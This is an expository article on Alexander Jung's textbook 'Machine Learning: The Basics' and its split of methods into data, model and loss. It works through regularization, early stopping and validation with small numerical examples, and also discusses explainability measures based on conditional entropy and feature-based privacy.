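# Alexander Jung's textbook "Machine Learning: The Basics" and its division of machine learning into data, model and loss

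## What is the book, and what are its three components?

In machine learning, a computer uses examples to derive a rule for predicting something that is hard to find out directly, such as whether a tumour is malignant or how long a hike will take. *Machine Learning: The Basics* (2022) is an introductory textbook by Alexander Jung, who teaches at Aalto University in Finland, and is published by Springer. Jung describes machine learning methods as combinations of data, model and loss, and he wants readers to be able to break down any method they meet into these three components.

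Jung developed the three-component scheme for fast-growing classes of students from many different fields, as he explains in *A Three-Component Perspective on Machine Learning*, a web page about his teaching. In the January 2022 abstract, he also aims the book at engineers who must choose a method for an application and at people who manage teams of engineers and data scientists. Aalto University recommends it in *Featured books* as a companion to a first course. Readers need to know vectors, matrices, derivatives and some elementary probability. When a topic requires more mathematics, Jung tends to give the idea and refer to the specialist literature.

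The book's ten chapters fill 200 pages. Chapter 2, on the three components, is the longest at 38 pages, and chapter 3 shows how well-known methods arise from them. Chapters 4 to 7 cover learning by minimizing the average loss, the algorithms that do this, how to check the result on new data, and how to improve its performance on such data. Chapters 8 and 9 cover clustering and feature learning, and chapter 10 covers transparent and explainable methods.

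The scheme reflects a view of how science works. In a short companion paper, *Components of Machine Learning*, Jung (2019) cites the philosopher Karl Popper and presents machine learning as an automated version of the scientific cycle of forming a hypothesis about some phenomenon, comparing its predictions with observations, revising it and repeating the process. A hypothesis can be a simple rule, such as that morning rain means wet grass by evening, or a broad theory, such as relativity. A computer can complete the cycle in a fraction of a second, using billions of data points. The analogy is limited because, in the book's methods, an engineer fixes the set of candidate hypotheses beforehand and the computer searches only that set, whereas a scientist whose candidates all fail can think of a new one.

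Jung posted the first version of the text on arXiv in May 2018. The draft of May 2019 had the title *Machine Learning: Basic Principles* and no chapter on explainability. The latest arXiv version dates from January 2022, and Springer published the printed book, Jung's *Machine Learning* (2022), on the 22nd of that month. In the 2019 draft, Jung introduced features and labels with the prices of two cryptocurrencies, but in the Springer edition he plots the lowest and highest temperatures of a day instead.

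### Data

Both the 2019 draft and the Springer edition use a cleaning robot called Rumba as a running example. Rumba has an on-board camera, and the task is to determine from each snapshot where in the room the robot took it.

Each snapshot is a *data point*. Jung (2022), in *Components of ML*, the second chapter of the Springer edition, uses this term for any unit that carries information, such as a customer, a disease, a cow in a herd, a single tree or a whole forest. He divides the properties of a data point into features and labels. *Features* are easy to measure or compute. For Rumba they are the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, so a snapshot of 512 by 512 pixels has n = 3 · 512 · 512 = 786,432 features, which Jung stacks into a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The *label*, written y, is the property that one wants to know and that takes more effort to obtain. Here it is a coordinate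 of the robot's position.

The feature space 𝒳 is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the label space 𝒴 is the set of all possible labels. Jung calls a problem *regression* if the label is a number on a continuous scale, such as a distance in metres, and *classification* if the label is one of a limited number of categories. Rumba's position can be the label in either kind of problem, because it may be a coordinate in metres or a row number in a grid laid over the floor.

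A data set consists of m data points, and Jung's rule of thumb is that m should be much larger than n, the number of features. For Rumba's raw pixels, this would mean millions of snapshots with known positions. Jung suggests two solutions. One is to get more data, if necessary by creating new data points from existing ones. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when rotated or enlarged, so the original label still applies. The other is to use fewer features.

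The engineer chooses all three components, and Jung calls each a "design choice". The choice of features is the most obvious case, because mathematics does not determine which features are right. An app that detects coughing from three-second recordings can use the amplitudes of the sound wave as features, about 132,000 of them at the usual sampling rate, or it can turn the recording into a picture of its frequencies and use the pixels.

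The label is also a choice, though less obviously, since it can seem to be the truth that the method has to find. For Jung, choosing a label amounts to choosing a question. In his example, two developers start from the same photograph of a mountain with a lake in front of it. One wants to predict how long the hike to the mountain will take, the other the temperature of the water. Some questions are also harder than others. In the 2019 draft, a robot mower that only has to tell grass from everything else has an easier problem than one that must tell grass, soil and tiles apart.

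Whether a quantity is a feature or a label depends on the application, and Jung calls the distinction "somewhat blurry". Whether a person has the flu is normally a label, because it takes a physician to find out, but where testing is cheap it can be a feature. When a few sensors break, their missing readings become labels to predict from the remaining readings. The cryptocurrency example in the 2019 draft unintentionally illustrates the blurriness. Jung sets out to predict the price of Bitcoin from that of Ethereum, but some pages later Bitcoin is the feature and Ethereum the label.

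### Model

A *hypothesis* is a function h that takes the features of a data point and returns a predicted label, ŷ = h(x). A good hypothesis returns a ŷ close to the true label y. The *model*, which Jung also calls the *hypothesis space*, is the set ℋ of all hypotheses a given method can choose from.

One could in principle admit every function from 𝒳 to 𝒴. In the 2019 draft Jung shows with a reduced version of the robot's task why nobody does. Suppose that the camera delivers only black-and-white images of 512 by 512 pixels, and that the question is merely whether Rumba is moving towards its charging station. There are 2^(512²) possible images. A classifier assigns one of two answers to each of them, so the number of different classifiers is

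2^(2^(512²)).

The exponent 2^(512²) alone has almost 79,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe, which Jung gives for comparison, has 81. In the Springer edition, he makes the same point with 1,000 pixels, which gives a count of 2^(2^1000).

A hypothesis space must be large enough to contain at least one good predictor, but small enough for a computer to search it and evaluate its hypotheses in reasonable time. For example, the relation between the pixels of an image and the presence of a cat is far from linear, so a space of linear functions will most likely contain no good cat detector. A very large space also risks overfitting, in which a hypothesis matches the examples by luck and does badly on other data.

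What "small enough" means is a subtler matter than the enormous count suggests. As a remedy for Rumba, Jung proposes in the draft to admit only classifiers that depend on the nine pixels in the top left corner of the image. Nine black-and-white pixels can form 512 patterns, which leaves 2^512 classifiers, or roughly 10^154, still far more than there are atoms. The search is nevertheless easy. A computer can go through the 512 patterns one at a time and give each the answer that was right most often in the examples. Structure matters more than number here, and the same holds for the model that Jung uses most, the space of linear maps

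h(x) = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

This space contains infinitely many functions, but a vector w of n weights specifies each one. A program can therefore search for a function by searching over vectors, and fast hardware and software exist for vector computations.

The choice of model depends partly on the available computing equipment. Someone with only a spreadsheet might use look-up tables. Linear maps suit a small embedded device, and a cloud data centre allows large neural networks. Jung also suggests a model for Python programmers, consisting of all subroutines with one input, one output and fewer than 100 lines.

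The size of an infinite hypothesis space can't be measured by counting, so in the Springer edition Jung defines the *effective dimension* as the largest number D such that, for any D data points with different features, some hypothesis in the space reproduces all D labels exactly. Linear maps of n features have effective dimension n, if the features vary continuously and one ignores coincidences of probability zero. Jung also gives n for polynomials of degree up to n in a single feature, but the correct value is n + 1. For example, a straight line has degree one and can pass through any two points with different features.

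### Loss

The third component decides which hypothesis in the space counts as best. A *loss function* assigns a number L((x, y), h) to a data point and a hypothesis, and the number is large when the prediction is bad. For numeric labels the usual first choice is the squared error, (y − h(x))². Averaging the loss over a data set gives the *empirical risk*,

L̂(h) = (1/m) · [L((x⁽¹⁾, y⁽¹⁾), h) + … + L((x⁽ᵐ⁾, y⁽ᵐ⁾), h)],

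and *empirical risk minimization* means choosing the hypothesis in ℋ for which this average is smallest. To compute it one must know the true labels, so somebody has to record Rumba's actual position for a good number of snapshots.

A loss that suits one task can be misleading in another. Jung shows this with four data points, each with a single feature x and a label of −1 or 1. The points at x = 1 and x = 2 have the label −1, and those at x = 5 and x = 7 have the label 1. A hypothesis classifies a point by the sign of h(x), and the size of h(x) expresses confidence. The constant hypothesis h(x) = 1 gets half the points wrong, while h(x) = 2(x − 3) gets all four right. Yet the average squared error is 2 for the constant and 17 for the perfect classifier. Most of the 17 comes from the point at x = 7, where the second hypothesis returns 8, a confident and correct answer that the squared error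 penalizes because it differs from the label by 7.

Three other losses rank the two candidates properly:

- The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. It averages 0.5 for the constant and 0 for the better classifier.
- The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·h(x)}, gives 1 and 0.
- The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·h(x))), gives about 0.81 and 0.04.

The 0/1 loss is the easiest to interpret, because its average is the error rate, but it is the hardest to minimize. It is flat except where it jumps, so an algorithm has no slope to follow. The logistic loss has a slope everywhere, but an average logistic loss of 0.1 is hard to interpret in practice. Jung advises using one loss for learning and, where useful, another for the final evaluation.

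Loss functions also differ in their robustness to corrupted data. In the 2019 paper, Jung fits a straight line to a set of points, corrupts one point, and fits again. The line shifts markedly with the squared error, but much less with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. He adds that this robustness makes the minimization harder, but mistakenly gives as the reason that the Huber loss is not differentiable. It is differentiable, because its two pieces meet with the same slope. The objection applies to the absolute error |y − h(x)|, which has a kink at zero. The paper's formula for the logistic loss also has a stray minus sign, which the Springer edition does not repeat.

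### How the choices produce familiar methods

With the three components in place, Jung can describe the standard methods as rows in a table.

| Method | Data | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | numeric features, numeric label | linear maps | squared error |
| Logistic regression | numeric features, two classes | linear maps | logistic loss |
| Support vector machine | numeric features, two classes | linear maps | hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights |
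| Decision tree | any features, any label | flowcharts of tests, up to a set depth | free choice |
| Deep learning | numeric features, number or class | neural networks with many layers | free choice, usually one with a slope |

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and returns a fixed prediction at the end of each path. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

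Logistic regression and the support vector machine differ only in the loss, if the penalty counts as part of the loss, as it does for Jung. In the 2019 draft he expects the support vector machine to make fewer errors, arguing that the hinge loss is the best convex approximation to the 0/1 loss, but he does not support this with a comparison on data. Linear regression and deep learning, which seem very different, differ only in the model when both use the squared error on the same data. Jung uses this pair to promote the scheme. Linear and logistic regression share a model but differ in both the labels and the loss.

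Other methods fit into more than one row because they can be divided into data, model and loss in more than one way. Polynomial regression, for example, fits a curve such as w₁ + w₂x + w₃x² to the data. One can regard it as linear regression with a larger model, or as the same linear model applied to different data, with the three features 1, x and x² replacing the single feature x. Jung points out this equivalence and uses it to enlarge any model by transforming the features first.

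In his 2019 paper, Jung says that many methods are combinations of the three components, while on his teaching page he says that any method is. He includes reinforcement learning there, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but says only that the rewards are used to construct the loss.

### Clustering, where nobody supplies labels

Clustering is harder to fit into the definitions. The task is to sort data points into groups of similar ones, and the data contain no labels. In the 2019 draft, Jung treats the group to which a point belongs as its label, which is unknown for every point. Clustering then becomes an extreme case of classification in which the method can use only the positions of the feature vectors. For example, Jung describes snapshots by their redness and greenness and wants to separate grass from everything else. If the method separates the two groups perfectly,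 a person needs to look at only one snapshot to know the labels of all of them.

The best-known procedure, *k-means*, starts from k provisional centres, with k chosen by the user. It assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until little changes. Jung shows that each step either lowers or leaves unchanged the average squared distance between the data points and the centres of their groups. He calls this average the clustering error and treats it as an empirical risk, which makes k-means another instance of empirical risk minimization.

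K-means fits the three components less neatly than the example in the table above. Rumba's loss compares a prediction with a measured position. The clustering error measures only how tight the groups are, with no true answer to compare against, so a low value does not guarantee that the groups correspond to grass and its absence. K-means is also only one procedure for minimizing this error. Its alternating steps need not reach the lowest possible value, so the final grouping can depend on where the centres start as well as on the data, model and loss.

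In the abstract of the 2019 version, Jung named the hypothesis space, the loss function and the optimization method as the choices that generate different machine learning methods. In the January 2022 abstract, the three components are data, model and loss. The book itself changed less than the abstract, since the body of the May 2019 draft already lists data, hypothesis space and loss as the main components, and the Springer edition keeps a full chapter on gradient-based optimization. But because optimization no longer counts as a component, Jung has to explain its effects through the other three. In the 2022 abstract, for example, he says that early stopping, which means halting an algorithm before it reaches the minimum, works by shrinking the effective hypothesis space.

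## How does the book get from the three components to predictions on new data?

A learned hypothesis is useful only if its loss is small on data points that nobody has seen yet, such as tomorrow's weather or the next patient. To reason about such points, Jung treats all data points, old and new, as independent random draws from one probability distribution p(x, y). This is the *i.i.d. assumption*, short for "independent and identically distributed". Under it, every hypothesis h has a *risk*, which is its expected loss,

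L̄(h) = E{L((x, y), h)},

or its average loss over an endless supply of data points from p.

Nobody can compute the risk, because p is unknown. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, describe the empirical risk, the average loss on the available data, as the most widely used substitute. The law of large numbers justifies this substitute for a hypothesis chosen before seeing the data, because the average loss over m independent draws approaches the risk as m grows.

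The substitute can fail if there are too few data points or if they are not i.i.d. draws. The second problem is common because the world changes, so Pfau and Jung suggest continuously measuring the loss on recent data and retraining when necessary.

Even with i.i.d. data, the learned hypothesis tends to have an average training loss below its risk, because it was chosen to minimize the loss on those particular data. In the 2019 draft, Jung illustrates this with a child who learns the word "tractor" from nine pictures, one of which is an ocean wave mislabeled as a tractor. A child who memorizes the pictures will mistake waves for tractors at the beach. A linear map can also fit wrong labels exactly when there are at least as many features as training points.

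### Minimizing the average loss

A small example, which is not from the book, is enough to follow the whole procedure. The training points (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), the model consists of the maps h(x) = wx, and the loss is the squared error. The average loss is

f(w) = (1/3) · [(1 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + (2 − 3w)²] = (14 − 26w + 14w²)/3.

The slope of the average training loss, (28w − 26)/3, is zero at w = 13/14 ≈ 0.929. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) therefore chooses h(x) = 0.929x, with an average training loss of 0.643.

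For linear maps of n features, a similar calculation gives a formula for the best weights, but it involves inverting a matrix with n rows and n columns. For Rumba's 786,432 pixel features, this matrix would have more than 600 billion entries. *Gradient descent* avoids the inversion. It starts from a guess w⁽⁰⁾ and repeatedly takes a step downhill,

w⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = w⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · ∇f(w⁽ᵏ⁾),

where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of slopes, and α is the step size, also called the learning rate. In the example, with w for the current weight, the update is

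w + (2α/3) · [(1 − w) · 1 + (3 − 2w) · 2 + (2 − 3w) · 3].

Each step corrects the weight using the prediction errors, each multiplied by its feature value. At w = 0 the errors are 1, 3 and 2 and these products sum to 13, so a step size of 0.05 gives w = 0.433. The next steps give 0.664, 0.788 and 0.853, and each removes 7/15 of the remaining distance to 13/14.

If α is too small, progress is slow, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot. Jung recommends a safe limit of 1 divided by the largest second derivative of f. That derivative is 28/3 here, so α can be up to 3/28 ≈ 0.107. In the 2019 draft, however, he omits a factor of 2 from the second derivative for linear regression. His recipe would give α = 3/14 here, and w would alternate between 0 and 13/7 forever.

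With billions of data points, computing even a single gradient takes a lot of computing power. *Stochastic* gradient descent uses one random data point per step instead of all of them, and the steps must gradually shrink to limit the resulting noise. Decision trees have no gradient to follow, so programs grow them one test at a time, looking for the test that lowers the average loss most.

### Checking the result on other data

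Testing whether a hypothesis works beyond its training data requires labelled data points that were not used to choose it. Jung calls the use of separate data for training and validation a "golden rule". The engineer splits the data at random, learns a hypothesis from the training set and computes its average loss on the validation set. Jung gives no general rule for the sizes of the two sets. In *k-fold cross-validation*, the engineer repeats the procedure k times with different splits, so the result depends less on a single lucky or unlucky split.

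Suppose the validation set in the example consists of the point (4, 3). The learned hypothesis predicts 3.714, so the validation loss is 0.510. A single point is only for illustration, since the loss on one point is almost useless as an estimate of the risk.

The two losses mean more when there is a third number to compare them with. In the 2019 draft this is the error that the engineer is willing to tolerate. Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, a later book that goes over the same ground, uses a baseline. It can come from an existing method, from human experts such as dermatologists who judge images of skin, or from a probabilistic model of the data, which determines the lowest possible risk. He distinguishes four cases:

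- Both losses are close to the baseline. There is little left to improve.
- The validation loss is much larger than the training loss. This suggests overfitting, and the remedies are more data, a smaller model or regularization.
- The two losses are similar but far above the baseline. The model may be too small, or the optimization algorithm may not be working properly.
- The training loss is much larger than the validation loss. The validation set may be too small, or the data may violate the i.i.d. assumption.

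In the 2019 draft, Jung attributed the last case to the optimization, arguing that the training loss should always be smaller than the validation loss. His later explanation is better, because the example disproves this claim. The exact minimizer, w = 13/14, has a training loss of 0.643 and a validation loss of only 0.510.

Validation also helps to choose a model. The engineer applies ERM to each candidate model and keeps the one whose learned hypothesis has the smallest validation loss. Jung's candidates in the draft include polynomials of increasing degree. With the same four data points, the results are:

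| Model | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| constants, w₀ | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| lines through the origin, wx | 0.643 | 0.510 |
| all straight lines, w₀ + w₁x | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| parabolas, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² | 0.000 | 25.000 |

The parabola has the lowest training loss because it passes through all three training points, but it predicts −2 at x = 4, where the label is 3. The straight line with an intercept has the lowest validation loss, so the engineer chooses it. Its validation loss is exactly zero only by coincidence. The chosen model's validation loss generally underestimates its risk, because the engineer chose the model for its low validation loss. A fair estimate requires another set of data points, usually called the test set.

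### Bias and variance

Why does a larger model help at first and then hurt? Jung answers this in the draft with what he calls a toy model of the data. The label is a linear function of n features plus random noise of variance σ², and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The engineer uses only the first r features and learns their weights from m training points, where m is larger than r + 1. The expected squared error on a new data point is then

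B² + V + σ².

The squared *bias* B² is the sum of the squares of the true weights that the model leaves out, so it shrinks as r grows. The *variance* V measures how much the learned weights would change between random training sets. Jung obtains V = σ²r/(m − r − 1), which grows with r. With 20 training points and σ² = 1, V is 0.06 for one feature, 1.1 for ten and 18 for eighteen. No method can remove the last term, σ², because it is noise in the labels.

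Jung's formula for V is exact only if the omitted features have no influence on the label. Otherwise they act as additional noise, and V is (σ² + B²)r/(m − r − 1). The expected error is then

(σ² + B²) · (m − 1)/(m − r − 1),

and the trade-off remains, since the first factor falls or stays the same as r grows while the second rises. In a real application the true weights are unknown, so an engineer cannot calculate the best r this way and has to rely on validation.

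### Regularization through loss, model or data

Choosing r changes the size of the model in whole steps, while regularization can change it gradually. Pfau and Jung connect the risk of overfitting to the ratio between the effective dimension of the model and the number of data points. They list three ways to lower it, one for each component, and call them "essentially equivalent". In the example, all three can lead to the same hypothesis:

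- To change the loss, one adds the penalty w² to the average loss. The sum is (14 − 26w + 17w²)/3, which is smallest at w = 13/17 ≈ 0.765.
- To change the model, one admits only weights with |w| ≤ 13/17. Since f falls all the way from 0 to 13/14, the best admissible weight is the largest, 13/17.
- To change the data, one adds the artificial data point (√3, 0), whose loss is 3w². The four losses add up to 14 − 26w + 17w², which is again smallest at w = 13/17.

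The average loss on the three original training points rises from 0.643 to 0.768, and the validation loss falls from 0.510 to 0.003. The fall in validation loss is partly luck, because the penalty pulls the weight towards zero whether or not the true weight is smaller than the learned one. If the validation point's label were 4 instead of 3, the same regularization would raise the validation loss from 0.082 to 0.886.

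Adding λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, turns linear regression into *ridge regression*. In the toy model with many training points, this multiplies the learned weights by roughly 1/(1 + λ). The squared bias becomes about (λ/(1 + λ))²‖w‖², where w is now the true weights, and the variance becomes about σ²n/(m(1 + λ)²). Jung's draft omits the squares on both fractions, but he is right that a larger λ increases the bias and reduces the variance. With the squares included, the sum of squared bias and variance is smallest at λ = σ²n/(m‖w‖²), so the best λ is larger when the labels are noisier or the data set is smaller.

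A hypothesis ĥ that minimizes the average loss plus a penalty λR(h) is also a solution of plain ERM in the smaller model that contains only the hypotheses with R(h) ≤ R(ĥ). If any hypothesis in that smaller model had a smaller average loss than ĥ, its penalized loss would be smaller too, contradicting the choice of ĥ. This holds for any model, loss and penalty, including penalties for poor explainability. However, a given bound on R(h) does not always have a matching λ. Jung (2022, *Regularization*, Chapter 7 of the Springer edition) refers to the theory of convex duality for the exact relation.

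The bound 13/17 is specific to the three training points. With other data, λ = 1 corresponds to a different bound, which one can generally find only by solving the problem. The book's definition of effective dimension also doesn't capture the gradual shrinking. Under any bound on w, however large, some labels are too large for the model to reproduce, so the definition, taken literally, gives an effective dimension of zero.

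The equivalence with artificial data is narrower, because it depends on the squared error and on linear maps. For n features, it requires n artificial points, each with the value √(mλ) for a different feature, 0 for the others, and the label 0. Jung prefers a more natural construction. He replaces every training point with many copies that have the same label and adds random noise to their features. If the noise has variance σ² in each feature, the average loss over the copies approaches the original loss plus σ²‖w‖². This is ridge regression with λ = σ², so noise of variance 1 would again give w = 13/17 in the example. In the Springer chapter, Jung mistakenly gives λ = nσ², which is correct only for a single feature, but his formula in *Federated Learning* is right.

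New measurements add information about the weight that a penalty does not contain, although Pfau and Jung include them among the three equivalent approaches. If the engineer moves the point (4, 3) into the training set, ERM gives w = 25/30 ≈ 0.833. The weight falls because a smaller weight fits the new point better, and a point with a larger label could have raised it.

In the Springer edition, Jung presents regularization as an alternative to validation when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside. He interprets the penalty as an estimate of how much the loss will increase on new data. The penalty's weight, λ, can't be chosen by minimizing the training loss, which is always lowest at λ = 0. In *Federated Learning*, Jung suggests choosing λ either through an analysis with a probabilistic model or by comparing training and validation losses for different values. The second method again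 requires a validation set.

### Early stopping

Early stopping regularizes without any change to the data, the model or the loss. It usually relies on a validation set: *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recommends checking the validation loss during training and stopping where it is lowest. With the step size of 0.05, the example develops as follows:

| Steps | w | Training loss | Validation loss |
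|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.667 | 9.000 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 1.787 | 1.604 |
| 2 | 0.664 | 0.968 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.853 | 0.669 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.889 | 0.650 | 0.307 |
| no limit | 0.929 | 0.643 | 0.510 |

The training loss falls with every step, but the validation loss is lowest after the third and then rises again.

Jung attributes this effect to a smaller *effective* hypothesis space, which the same steps illustrate. The model still contains every map wx, but in three steps from zero the algorithm gets no further than w = 0.788. Exact minimization over the smaller model |w| ≤ 0.788 would give the same hypothesis, and so would adding a penalty of about 0.83w². *EarlyStopping* (2025), which introduces a Python package for choosing the stopping point, also treats stopping as an implicit counterpart to an explicit penalty.

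The match is exact here because there is only one weight. With several weights, gradient descent approaches the minimum faster in some directions than in others. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights more in some directions than in others, but generally by different amounts, so usually no single λ reproduces the result of stopping early.

The effective space also depends on where the algorithm starts. If gradient descent starts from w = 2 instead of 0, three steps lead to w = 1.091, where the validation loss is 1.862, compared with 0.510 at the minimum. Early stopping keeps the weights close to their initial values, so it resembles a penalty on large weights only if those initial values are close to zero.

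## How does the book treat explainability, privacy and trustworthiness?

A hypothesis can have a small loss on new data and still be unacceptable, for example because nobody can understand its predictions or it reveals a patient's diagnosis. The Springer edition ends with a twelve-page chapter called "Transparent and Explainable ML". In the January 2022 abstract, Jung attributes privacy protection to the choice of features and explainability to the choice of hypothesis space. In its description of the book, Springer attributes both to the choices of model, data and loss together. Jung's papers with colleagues on these subjects support Springer's broader account.

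### Explaining a prediction to a particular person

The two common approaches to explainability are to use a model simple enough to understand, such as a small decision tree, and to probe a complicated model by changing the features and observing how the prediction changes. Neither usually takes the user's background into account. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, object that a linear regression with a few features may be clear to someone who studied machine learning but a black box to someone who never learned linear algebra.

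The *user summary* is a number u that represents what a person already understands about a data point. It could be the prediction the person would make with a simpler method, or a property the person would notice, such as the distance between the eyes in a photograph of a face. An *explanation* e is another quantity computed from the features, which the person receives with the prediction ŷ. A good explanation removes much of the person's uncertainty about ŷ.

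Entropy measures this uncertainty. If the possible predictions have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, their entropy in bits is

H(ŷ) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose that a bank's program approves half of all loan applications. The entropy of its decision is then 1 bit. The *conditional entropy* H(ŷ|u) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows u. It is 0 bits if u settles the decision, and 1 bit if u has no bearing on it. Jung and Nardelli measure the value of an explanation by the *conditional mutual information*,

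I(e; ŷ|u) = H(ŷ|u) − H(ŷ|u, e),

which is the amount by which e reduces the remaining uncertainty.

The best explanation therefore depends on the person. Suppose the program approves only applicants who have a high income and no missed payments, and that half of the applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. For someone who knows nothing about an applicant, the decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and learning either fact removes 0.31 bits. Someone who already knows the income has 0.5 bits of uncertainty left. For them, the payment record is the better explanation because it removes all of that uncertainty, while repeating the income removes none.

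For numeric predictions, Jung and Nardelli solve the case in which the features are normally distributed, the prediction ŷ and the user's summary u are linear functions of them, and an explanation consists of at most s features. The best explanation is then the set of features that, together with u, gives the most accurate linear formula for ŷ. If ŷ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, with independent features of equal variance, the best single feature is x₁ for a person without relevant knowledge, but x₂ for a person whose summary is x₁. To find the best set in practice, an algorithm needs examples for which the user has supplied u. Trying every set takes too long when there are many features, so Jung and Nardelli suggest the Lasso, a faster approximation that works if the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u.

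The article's demonstration uses an aerial photograph of Helsinki. The task is to predict a pixel's grey value from the pixels in two adjacent rectangles, and the user summary is the average grey value of those pixels. The article describes only this set-up, and the results are in an accompanying notebook. Because the summary is an assumption about what an experienced person might use, the demonstration can't show that anyone understands the predictions better.

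The measure also has a more basic weakness. If e may be any function of the features, repeating "refused" counts as a perfect explanation of a refusal, because no explanation removes more uncertainty than the prediction itself. Jung and Nardelli avoid this by restricting the permitted explanations, for instance to a few features. The restriction has to make the explanation comprehensible, because mutual information measures only how informative it is.

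### Learning predictions that the user can anticipate

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, a preprint that Jung co-wrote, change the hypothesis instead of adding an explanation to it. They choose the h that minimizes

L̂(h) + λ · Ĥ(h|u),

where L̂(h) is the average training loss and Ĥ(h|u) is an estimate of the conditional entropy of the predictions. A larger λ puts more weight on predictions that the user can anticipate. The user's contribution, which they call a *user signal*, can come from a survey, a list of keywords or even a recording of brain activity.

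In linear regression, they replace the entropy with the average of (h(x) − αu)², where α is whatever number makes this average smallest. The penalty is small if the predictions are roughly a multiple of the user signal. Its effect is easy to calculate for the three training points used earlier, (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), with h(x) = wx and λ = 6:

- A user gives the signals 1, 1 and 2. They roughly follow the feature values, so the weight falls only from 0.929 to 0.765, and the average training loss rises from 0.643 to 0.768.
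- Another user gives the signals 3, 0 and −1. No multiple of them resembles the feature values. The weight falls to 0.133, and the training loss rises to 3.60.

The second user can anticipate the predictions only because they hardly vary. A constant prediction has zero entropy for everyone, so a sufficiently large λ leads to a hypothesis that is perfectly "explainable" but useless. Predictions can also have zero entropy while contradicting the user, since a classifier that always returns the opposite of what the user expects is completely predictable to anyone who has noticed the pattern.

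Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty can also improve accuracy. If the user signal correlates strongly with the true label, it acts as expert knowledge and guides the learning.

Their first experiment uses daily temperatures at Nuuksio in Finland from January 2020 to December 2021. The feature is the day's lowest temperature, the label is the highest, and the user signal is a perturbed copy of the label. As they loosen the limit on the conditional entropy, the average loss falls until the weight reaches its unrestricted optimum. This had to happen, since loosening a limit can never raise the smallest achievable training loss. Because the user signal is made from the label, the experiment illustrates the trade-off but doesn't test whether the signal matches anyone's understanding.

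The second experiment uses a decision tree to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. A tweet's label is 1 if most of the people who rated it considered it hateful or offensive. The features are normalized word frequencies. The user signal is 1 if the tweet contains at least one of the five words that occur most often in tweets with label 1. The tree first tests the user signal and then applies at most two further tests. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 90% of the tweets, and it classified 92.9% of the rest correctly.

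They give no accuracy for an ordinary tree of the same size, for the keyword rule alone, or for a classifier that flags every tweet, so it is unclear how the user signal affected accuracy. They describe the two further tests as a limit of 2 bits on the conditional entropy, but a yes-or-no prediction never has more than 1 bit, so this limit excludes nothing. The design does guarantee that a user has to follow at most three tests. It also requires the user signal for every new tweet, which is easy with keywords but impractical with brain recordings.

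The journal version, *Explainable empirical risk minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2024), keeps the entropy penalty and the same two applications. In the preprint, a formula generates both user signals, and no person had to anticipate a prediction.

### Is a predictable method an explained one?

Someone can anticipate a prediction without knowing the reason for it. Applicants may learn from experience that a bank refuses everyone from their district, and then predict its decisions well. They still don't know whether the program uses the address, the income or something else, or what they could change. Conversely, a complete list of weights describes exactly how a linear model works, but few people could use it to predict the output.

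The difference matters because people need explanations partly to contest decisions. Pfau and Jung give this as the purpose of transparency in their 2025 developer guide. They mention *counterfactual* explanations and the European court case C-203/22, which drew attention to them. These explanations state what would have to be different about a person for the decision to change, which a small conditional entropy does not show.

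The result also depends on how one measures u. Adding information to a user signal can never raise the conditional entropy, so the same hypothesis can look more explainable after a longer survey. If u contains all the features, every fixed hypothesis has zero conditional entropy, even a neural network that nobody understands.

Pfau and Jung use a more direct measure, the average disagreement between the labels a user predicts for some test points and those the hypothesis predicts. Test points close to a particular case show how well the user can follow the method there, and a representative sample shows how well the user can follow it overall. For a panel of experts, one can compare the hypothesis with their average prediction.

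This measure no longer rewards a classifier for reversing the user's expectations, but it does reward one for repeating the user's mistakes. If a program found skin cancers that a dermatologist overlooked, it would count as less explainable to that dermatologist because of those cases, even though they are where it is most useful.

### Does explainability belong to the model?

Pfau and Jung can use the measure of disagreement to achieve explainability through any of the three components. They can add the disagreement to the loss as a penalty, add the test points to the training data with the user's predictions as labels, or restrict the model to hypotheses with little disagreement. The first two are equivalent if both use the same loss function and the penalty has weight m′/m, where m is the number of training points and m′ is the number of test points.

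Jung can also defend the claim in the 2022 abstract that explainability comes from the hypothesis space, because the penalty, like any regularization, corresponds to a smaller model. But which hypotheses belong to this smaller model depends on the user, so the engineer can't select it without data about that person. For example, shallow decision trees are explainable only to people who can follow them.

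The entropy penalty is harder to fit into the book's division of data, model and loss than the disagreement is. The book's loss functions apply to one data point at a time, but conditional entropy depends on how the predictions vary across all data points with the same u.

Explanations that accompany a prediction fit into the model. Pfau and Jung let the hypothesis return a pair, (e(x), ŷ), where e(x) is the explanation and ŷ is the prediction. For the sentence "The lecture was bad", it could predict "negative" and highlight the word "bad".

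### Privacy through features, and its limits

The choice of features can protect a person's sensitive attribute s, such as a diagnosis, from those who see the features. Pfau and Jung stress that deleting s from the data is typically not enough, because other features may reveal it. They describe a method called the *privacy funnel*, which replaces the features x with new ones, Φ(x). The method minimizes the mutual information between Φ(x) and s while keeping that between Φ(x) and the label y above a set level. Using no features at all would give perfect privacy but poor predictions.

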